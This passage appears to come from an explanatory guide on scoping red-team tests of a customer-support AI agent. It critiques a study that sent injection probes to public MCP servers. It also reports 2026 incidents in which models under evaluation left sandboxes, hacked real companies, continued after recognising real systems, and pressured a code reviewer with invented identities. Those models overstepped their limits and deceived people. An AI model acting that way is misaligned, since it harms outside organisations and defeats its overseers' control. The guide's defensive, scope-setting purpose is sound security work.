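In a bug bounty, a company lists the systems that outsiders may test for flaws and pays for useful reports. If the support company's model provider runs a bounty, researchers may attack the provider's listed products, but the support agent isn't covered just because it uses the provider's model. Researchers also need to check what counts as a flaw. A programme for conventional software bugs may reject a report that a model followed a hidden instruction, even if the same instruction could make an agent leak customer records.

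A research safe harbour is a promise not to sue or penalise researchers who follow certain rules. It binds only the company that makes it. A model provider could promise not to suspend a researcher for attacking its model, but if the attack made an agent send a request to someone else's website, the promise would not protect the researcher from the website's owner or the police.

A written agreement with each vendor is safer for the support company than piecing together general promises. If a vendor refuses, the company can test a copy of the agent that doesn't use that vendor's systems.

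### A study that didn't ask

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested MCP servers on the public internet without first asking their owners. The study had four stages:

1. A program called Petrel collected possible server addresses from eleven sources, including code-sharing sites, MCP registries, internet-wide search engines and public logs of website certificates.
2. Petrel sent each address a handshake and recorded the ones that gave a valid reply. Four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers.
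3. A second program, Corvus, tested 414 of them. Some of its checks only examined what a server declared. Others called tools with text designed to reach a database or a command line, tried to read files outside the permitted area, or sent malformed messages.
4. Padilla reviewed the strongest results by hand. For the more serious ones, Padilla built a separate demonstration and ran it against the live server before reporting the flaw.

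The study found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. The other 226 servers rejected the probes, returned replies that didn't follow the protocol, or went offline before testing.

Padilla's main defences are that the servers were open to the public, the tests went no further than a minimal proof, and the maintainers heard about the flaws before the public did. Padilla also appeals to three of the Menlo principles, but not to Justice.

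#### Open to the public

Researchers can't assume that the owner of a publicly reachable server wants them to connect to it. Zhou and colleagues, for example, found an exposed server that held customer records.

A better version of the argument is that someone who lists a server in a public registry, without a login, is inviting strangers to use it, so it seems reasonable to request its tool list or call its tools in the ordinary way. But this justifies only ordinary use, and only of servers listed this way. Petrel also found addresses in certificate logs, where they appear as a by-product of setting up a secure website, whether or not the owner wants visitors.

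It is also doubtful that every tested server was open. Padilla writes that testing covered only servers with no authentication requirement, and that nobody obtained, tried or bypassed credentials. However, the paper's table for the third run counts only 106 of 464 servers as exposing tools without any credential. The study found 640 servers in all, so 176 were not in that run. Even if every one of those was open, the total would be

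106 + (640 − 464) = 282

Corvus tested 414 servers, so at least 132 apparently asked for a credential. The explanation may be innocent, since some servers may have had no tools to expose and others may have changed their settings between runs. But 34 of the 414 had OAuth, and Padilla describes servers whose access tokens were predictable or empty. A researcher can learn that a token is weak by reading published code or by trying the token, and Padilla doesn't explain which happened.

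#### Only a minimal proof

Padilla took real precautions. The study left out tests designed to overload a server and allowed at most three simultaneous connections to each of the big hosting platforms. The ethics section also says that standalone addresses were limited to one connection at a time, but the methods section says that all domains outside those platforms had no limit on simultaneous connections. The paper reports that nobody read or kept database content, and that the study submitted only harmless commands that print text.

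A tester may intend a test to be read-only, but can't be sure that it is without seeing the server's code. In one test, Padilla put a database condition into a search tool and got a much larger reply than usual. Padilla calls the injected text read-only, and in that tool it may have been. But a condition that matches every record would erase all of them if the server used it in a deletion rather than a search. The larger reply also means that extra records left the server. Padilla may not have looked at them, but had to receive them to measure their size.

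The same uncertainty applies to the tools. According to the methods section, Corvus sent injection attempts to each tool a server exposed, and the paper mentions no exception for tools that write. On a server like the support company's, those tools would include `send_email` and `delete_customer`. Most such calls would probably fail, but that likelihood doesn't adequately protect a stranger's data.

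One test hides a false tool definition inside an ordinary call, then checks whether the server's tool list has changed or the false definition appears in a later reply. If the list has changed, the test has altered the server, and the next agent to connect may read the false definition. Such a test is hard to reconcile with Padilla's statement that the probes didn't modify server state.

A command that only prints text still runs on a computer whose owner didn't agree to it. Under the UK's definition of unauthorised access, causing a computer to perform "any function" with the necessary intent and knowledge is enough, even if the result is trivial. Each run may also cost the owner money or set off an alarm that wakes an engineer at night.

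Restraint also weakens the evidence. One server had a `fetch_url` tool, like the support agent's. Corvus told it to contact an internal address where cloud machines can get their own credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for another request, and Padilla concluded that the server could reach the address. That is possible, but the reply would also have been late if the address was blocked and the request timed out. Padilla was right not to retrieve credentials, but this left the finding less certain. An owner who had agreed to the test could have settled the question from the server's logs.

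#### Disclosure afterwards

Padilla reported the flaws through GitHub's private advisory system and set a 90-day embargo to give maintainers time to fix them before publication. By the time of the paper, 19 advisories were public and 49 were still under embargo. The paper describes three cases in detail, and all three flaws were fixed. Reporting flaws privately under an embargo is much better than publishing them immediately or telling nobody.

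Reporting a flaw afterwards can't replace permission to test, because the test has already created the risk. The advisory system notifies the people who maintain the code, so a company running someone else's software may learn nothing. Where private reporting was unavailable, Padilla used issues on the project's page, which anyone can read if the project is public. An issue with enough detail could alert an attacker before the owner sees it.

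Of the 464 servers that Petrel confirmed in the third run, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Some may have closed for good, while others may have been running on laptops that someone had switched off. Padilla points out that a vulnerable server may disappear before a notice arrives, then reappear at another address with the same flaw.

The paper omits the principle of Justice, which is relevant because the people who bore the risk were often the least able to notice a problem or recover from it. Most of the people behind these servers, according to Padilla, are individual developers without an established process for security reports. Large companies with strict logins were less likely to be tested. The paper's treatment of Respect for Law and Public Interest is also thin, as it cites the disclosure process but doesn't discuss whether any computer-misuse law allowed the tests.

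In the United States, Padilla would have a good argument that the research met the Justice Department's definition of good faith, because it aimed to find flaws and get them fixed and included measures to limit harm. A prosecutor might question whether those measures were adequate for tools with unknown effects. A British court would ask whether the owner had authorised the access and, if not, whether the researcher knew that.

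### How much the public gained

The study's best-known figure is that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Padilla later calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key or token. The third run's figure of 106 out of 464 (about 23%) more directly measures the share of servers whose tools anyone could call. The two percentages describe different groups, so the second doesn't exactly correct the first, but 91.8% probably greatly overstates the share of open servers.

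The counts of particular flaws also need careful interpretation. Corvus flagged possible command injection on 38 servers, but Padilla hasn't yet measured how often its alerts are wrong. The 68 reported vulnerabilities are more reliable because they passed a manual check, though only by one person.

Finding these 68 flaws was still useful, because there is now a chance to fix them before a criminal finds them. A survey of tool lists and login settings would have missed many of them. It is harder to say whether Padilla could have found them with less risk to strangers.

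Some of these flaws could very likely have been found without testing a live agent. The advisories list the affected package and versions, so there was often published code to install. A researcher could run a copy with invented data and attack it freely. That would also reveal a flaw in how a search tool builds its database query. Live probes are necessary only for flaws that depend on the deployment, such as whether a particular server can reach its cloud host's credentials, although Padilla argues that findings like those in the advisories require them too.

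### Testing strangers' systems without asking

The best argument for unsolicited testing is the risk to people whose data is exposed. If a careless company puts its customers' records on an open server, those customers never agreed to that, and they have more to lose from silence than from a careful probe. Criminals can find the server without permission, using the same search engines as researchers. Some owners can't be identified and others would refuse, so a study of only those who agreed would mostly measure careful owners. Portuguese law recognises that useful research sometimes has to begin without explicit permission.

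But a tester who doesn't know what a tool does can't predict what harm calling it might do. The tester gets the credit for a discovery, while someone else suffers the consequences of a mistake. An owner who sees an injection attempt in the logs can't tell whether it came from a researcher or an attacker, and may spend a weekend investigating. The harm also grows as more people follow the example. Padilla has published Corvus for anyone to use, and a hundred researchers running it against the same small server would be a nuisance even if each was careful.

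The argument about customers' data is strong, but it supports warning owners much more than attacking their servers. Padilla's most alarming finding was that servers requiring no login advertised 687 tools that appeared to run commands. That count came largely from the tools' names and descriptions, so a researcher who saw such a list could warn the owner immediately, without running anything. Flaws in published code can be tested more safely and thoroughly on a private copy. The remaining flaws are mostly in private code or in how a particular server is set up, and a researcher should get the owner's permission before sending an attack to test for them.

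If the owner can't be found, the hosting platform can often help. It knows whose account the server belongs to, and it can pass on a warning or take the server offline.

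## Keeping a live test within its scope

Once the support company has permission from everyone who controls a system that its test will touch, it has to keep the test within scope, which is the set of systems, accounts, actions and times that the authorisation covers. A tester attacking an ordinary web server can usually do this by being careful, because they write each request and decide where to send it. When the target is an agent, the tester writes only the ticket, and the model's output determines what happens next.

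During a live test, an agent might do things the tester didn't ask for, and these might differ from one run to the next. For example, a test ticket might tell the agent to look up an invented customer, Anna Marsh, and email her phone number to the tester. The agent could do exactly that, or it could find a real customer called Anna March, follow a link in the ticket's signature, or cc an address from an older message.

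An agent can also reach systems and people outside the company without a security flaw, because `send_email` and `fetch_url` exist for that purpose. Mistakes are also harder to undo than in a website test, where an engineer can restore a broken page from a backup. Nobody can recall an email after a stranger has read it, and a payment or deletion may also be permanent.

### Production or a replica

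A replica is a separate copy of the agent that holds invented data. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) recommends testing on duplicates of production systems as one way to limit harm. It also warns that testers can learn too little if they are afraid of disturbing anything. On a replica, a tester can send a thousand malicious tickets, let the agent delete every customer record and then restore the data.

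Test copies differ from the deployed agent in ways nobody planned. An engineer may have given the copy's service account broader rights to save time. If a vendor's remote tool has no test version, the copy needs a stand-in for it. The person who approves the copy's emails is probably a tester, who expects something bad and has plenty of time to look for it. Some of these differences make the agent look less safe than it is and others make it look safer, so the tester can't correct for them by assuming the worst.

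How much a difference matters depends on the question.

| Question | Better place to answer it | Difference that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model obey a hidden instruction? | Replica | Very little, if the copy has the same model version, instructions, tool definitions and settings |
| Does the code in `search_customers` keep customers apart? | Replica | The copy must run the same code, but the records can be invented |
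| Could a ticket lead to a refund or a deletion? | Replica, after someone has read the live policies | The copy's account may have other rights, but a successful live test would do the harm itself |
| Does the person who approves emails notice a bad one? | Production | A tester playing that part is more alert than an employee with a queue of messages |
| Does anybody notice a run of strange tickets? | Production | The copy's alerts may go to nobody |
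| Which addresses can the server's machine contact? | Production, by reading the network rules | The copy sits on another network |

Most attacks can therefore run on the replica first. If 20 out of 1,000 test tickets succeed, the tester can send just those 20 to the live agent, a few times each. If all 20 fail there, a live guard or setting is probably stricter than the replica's, and the tester should find out which one.

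### Simulated tests that reached real companies

Testing an agent in a replica keeps the test within its scope only if the agent cannot reach systems outside the replica. In 2026 several AI companies and a government institute evaluated models in simulated networks, and some of the models attacked real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) gives the most detailed account of any of the companies. Anthropic was using test environments from Irregular, a firm that assesses models for security risks. In each evaluation, a Claude model had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that it did. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have gone online and found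 six in which a model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the simulated target, attacked the real company instead and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Opus 4.7 had also noted in its written reasoning that it was in a real system, but it continued.

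Other companies had also used Irregular's environments. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name. Meta confirmed a case to Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted by CTV News, it said that a misconfiguration at Irregular had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Google's case dated from May but became public last, in September. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, a Gemini model guessed a password at one company and used credentials it found in public repositories to enter two more. Google said the model stopped each time after identifying the services as real.

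Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the later disclosures to the same issue as in Anthropic's case, where the simulated target shared its name with a real domain. Irregular's engineers had checked the name they invented but missed a little-known domain that used it. They had also given the models the simulated target's internal addresses, and in most runs the models stayed within them. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. As The Record points out, the company doesn't give the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't check that rate.

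The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Incident Report* that it deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs it found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the code's reviewer, who refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

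Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. That implies Mythos 5 left the scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them.

### What carries over to a company's own agent

None of these was a red-team test of an agent at work for customers. The evaluators had told the models to attack something, often with tools that could run almost any command and with safeguards off. The support agent has a few narrow tools and a job that involves no hacking, so neither AISI's 8% of runs nor Irregular's one in 10,000 is an estimate of how often a test of it would go wrong. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks the first disclosures establish that the risk is real but not that there is an industry-wide pattern.

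The containment failures do apply here, because they had little to do with hacking skill. People believed a network was closed when it was open, or they opened it for one purpose without anticipating other ways it could be used. Either mistake could happen with a replica of the support agent. For example, an engineer might copy the production settings, including the address of the real mail service, and the replica would then send real emails.

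A short trial run won't reliably expose such a problem. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, a trial of 300 runs has about a 97% chance of missing it. Checking the network directly is faster and more reliable.

Instructions are a weak boundary for any agent, and in a test of the support agent they are hardly available at all. Anthropic thinks its models might have stayed offline if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt did name the networks in scope and several systems outside it, according to OpenAI, but it didn't explain what the agents could and couldn't do on the open internet. The support company can't even try this properly. If it tells the model that a ticket is a test and that real customers are off limits, it is no longer measuring how the model treats an ordinary ticket. It has to enforce the scope outside the model. (If a second model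 writes the malicious tickets, the company should explain the scope to that one, and give it no tool except the support form.)

A model's guess about whether its environment is real can also affect the result. Mythos 5 considered that its attack might be real, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections. A model in a crude replica might likewise follow a malicious ticket because its surroundings look fake, or refuse because it suspects a test. AISI still can't determine how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. This uncertainty is a good reason to make the replica's data look ordinary and to repeat a few of the attacks in production.

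### The scope document

Security testers usually write down the limits of a test in a document called the rules of engagement. NIST (2008) defines these as the detailed guidelines and constraints for a security test, settled before it starts. For an agent, the document should include each limit and how the company enforces it.

#### Targets and excluded parties

Irregular's case shows that a name is a poor way to identify a target. The document should identify each target by something unique, such as the server's address, the account's identifier or the exact model version. If the test includes invented companies or websites, somebody should recheck their names before every run, as Irregular now recommends, because anyone can register a matching domain at any time.

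Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope. A list of exclusions alone wouldn't be enough, because nobody can list every website that a model might visit. It still helps to name the outsiders that a mistake would be most likely to reach, such as real customers, the payment company and other agents that use the same MCP server, so that the people running the test can watch for them.

#### Test accounts and synthetic records

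The test should run under its own account. The tester can then switch that account off without stopping the live agent, and can easily find the account's actions in the logs. The account should have rights only to the test records, so the test won't show what the ordinary service account may do, but the auditor can learn that from the policies.

Synthetic records are invented customers and tickets. Each needs a mark that the database can check but the model never sees, such as a field that the tools don't return. Each should also contain a unique value, such as a customer number that appears nowhere else. If that number turns up in an email or a web server's log, the tester knows which record leaked and from which run. Email addresses in these records should belong to a domain that the company owns. The company also has to keep the invented customers out of its mailing lists and sales figures.

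It should be possible to carry out the attack in a test ticket using only the synthetic records. If the ticket asks for a customer who doesn't exist, the model may try similar names until it finds a real person. AISI found that some of its prompts had mistakenly led agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. It suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep, although some agents left the scope even when they could solve the task.

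#### Outbound traffic and caps

The network should block all outbound traffic except to the destinations in the document. AISI is adding fine-grained controls of this kind to its simulated networks, and now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet before the evaluation starts as one of the measures that could have prevented its incidents. For the support agent, an engineer should try to contact a forbidden address that the company owns, and confirm that the attempt fails. The engineer has to do this from every machine that runs a tool, because `fetch_url` runs on the server and a block on the harness's machine would not affect it.

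Caps limit how much can happen before somebody intervenes. If the agent performs *r* actions a minute, and the people in charge need *t*₁ minutes to notice a problem and *t*₂ minutes to stop the test, the number of further actions is at most

*r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

If an agent sends two emails a minute, and the testers take five minutes to notice a problem and one to stop the run, 12 emails will go out. Noticing often takes longer than stopping. AISI shut down its runs within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. A total cap also helps, because it applies even if nobody notices a problem. The document should cap the number of tickets, the tool calls in each run and the money spent on the model and paid tools.

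#### Watching and stopping

Someone should watch each live run and have the authority and means to stop it. AISI caught its incident through general security monitoring, which was not designed to follow evaluations, and it is now building monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

The person watching the test must see the agent's tool calls as well as the conversation. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) makes this point about PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for automating attacks on models. PyRIT can score an agent's statement that it will disable a firewall, but it doesn't record whether the agent called the firewall. An agent might also send a customer's details to a stranger and then write a polite refusal. A tester who scored only the text would record a failed attack and let the test continue.

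Alarms work better if they depend on where an action goes than on how suspicious it looks. Irregular found its logs hard to monitor because the models were supposed to be attacking things, so ordinary detectors flagged most of what they did. A red-team test has the same problem. But an email to an address outside the list is out of scope however innocent its text. Good stop conditions are events that a program can recognise without judgement:

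- a tool returns a record without the synthetic mark
- the agent tries to contact a person or system outside the list
- the server declares a tool that it did not declare when the test began
- the log stops recording, or the person watching leaves
- the test reaches one of its caps

Closing the conversation isn't enough to stop a test, because some tools keep running in the background after they reply. The tester should also disable the test account, cancel running jobs and hold unsent emails. The model's own restraint may help, but no plan should depend on it. Google reports that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, while Anthropic reports that only one of its three models did.

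Scarfone and colleagues advise testing outside business hours. At night the agent has fewer real tickets to mix up with the test ones, but the employees who approve emails have gone home, so the test can't measure whether they would catch a bad one. An engineer who could repair a mistake may also be asleep.

#### Clean-up and notification

After each run, the tester should remove the test tickets, any notes the agent saved for later sessions, and any accounts or files it created. Waiting until the end of the test is risky because one run can contaminate the next. In AISI's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's model had left in public view. The tester should keep the logs, though, because they are needed to establish how many runs went wrong. Outsiders may have to help with the rest of the clean-up, as GitHub did for AISI.

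The document should name a contact for every party the test could affect, and set a deadline for telling those it does affect. Anthropic identified its incidents by 24 July and wrote to the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published, it had reached only two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, and OpenAI heard about it on 3 August.

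Companies also disagree about when to tell the public. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) describes how Irregular informed the four labs in late July and each then disclosed its case separately. Google hadn't intended to announce its case. It considered an announcement unnecessary because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Even if the public doesn't need to be told, the owner of a system needs to know about any unauthorised access, because only the owner can check whether it did damage. The support company should therefore promise to tell anyone its test reaches by mistake, even if it believes no harm resulted.

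### The support agent's two data paths

The search of the support agent's graph found two ways for a customer's details to leave the company, one through `send_email` and one through `fetch_url`. If the company already plans to close one of these paths, it should do so before testing the agent. It can test the email path live, but it needs a replica to test the web path.

Every email passes through one mail service, which can check the recipient before sending it. The company can therefore run a test session on the production harness and server, under the test account, and have the mail service hold any message from that session that isn't addressed to a test mailbox. The database returns only synthetic customers and tickets to this account. The test can still show whether a customer who writes a malicious ticket can get the agent to send them another customer's details, which is the main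 question, because both customers can be synthetic.

The session should still offer the model all five tools, since removing one would change the model's input and perhaps its choices. But the harness blocks any call to `fetch_url` or `issue_refund` and ends the run. The tester counts that run separately, as an attempt by another route. If staff approve outgoing emails, the test messages go into their normal queue. The tester may tell them that a test is taking place that week, but not which messages belong to it.

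A scope document for this live test might contain the following entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Named targets | The production harness and server, by address; the exact model version; the test account |
| Excluded parties | Real customers, the payment company, website owners and every other agent on the server |
| Test accounts | One account for the agent and two mailboxes on the company's own domain |
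| Synthetic records | 50 customers and 60 tickets, with a hidden mark and a unique number in each |
| Outbound traffic | Email to the two mailboxes only; no web requests |
| Caps | 60 tickets, one at a time; ten tool calls and two emails per ticket; £100 in total |
| Person watching | A named engineer with a live view of the tool calls, who can disable the account |
| Stop conditions | Any unmarked record, any other recipient, a changed tool list, a gap in the log or a cap |
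| Clean-up | Delete the ticket and any saved notes after each run, and the account at the end |
| Notification | Model provider and mail vendor beforehand; anyone affected by mistake within 24 hours |

If the database can't restrict the test account to synthetic records, the live test should not go ahead. A misled model could look up a real customer and leak that customer's data in the email to the tester's mailbox.

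The path through `fetch_url` is harder to contain in production. The web request carries the data, so the disclosure happens before the tester has anything to inspect. The same server also fetches pages for staff answering real tickets, so a network block on its machine would interrupt their work. Without a block, a misled model could send a request to any website, or to an internal service where the request might change something. A live test might be reasonable if the company could limit the tool's destinations for the test session alone, but that would require new code in the tool being tested.

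On a replica, the company can block every destination except its own web server. The tester puts the malicious instruction in a ticket, and the web server's log shows whether an invented customer's number arrives. This measures how often the model follows the instruction, but not whether the production network would let the request out. An engineer can usually tell that from the network rules. If the rules are unclear, the engineer can send one fixed request, containing no customer data, from the production machine to the company's web server. The engineer types the address, so the result doesn't depend on the model's behavior.
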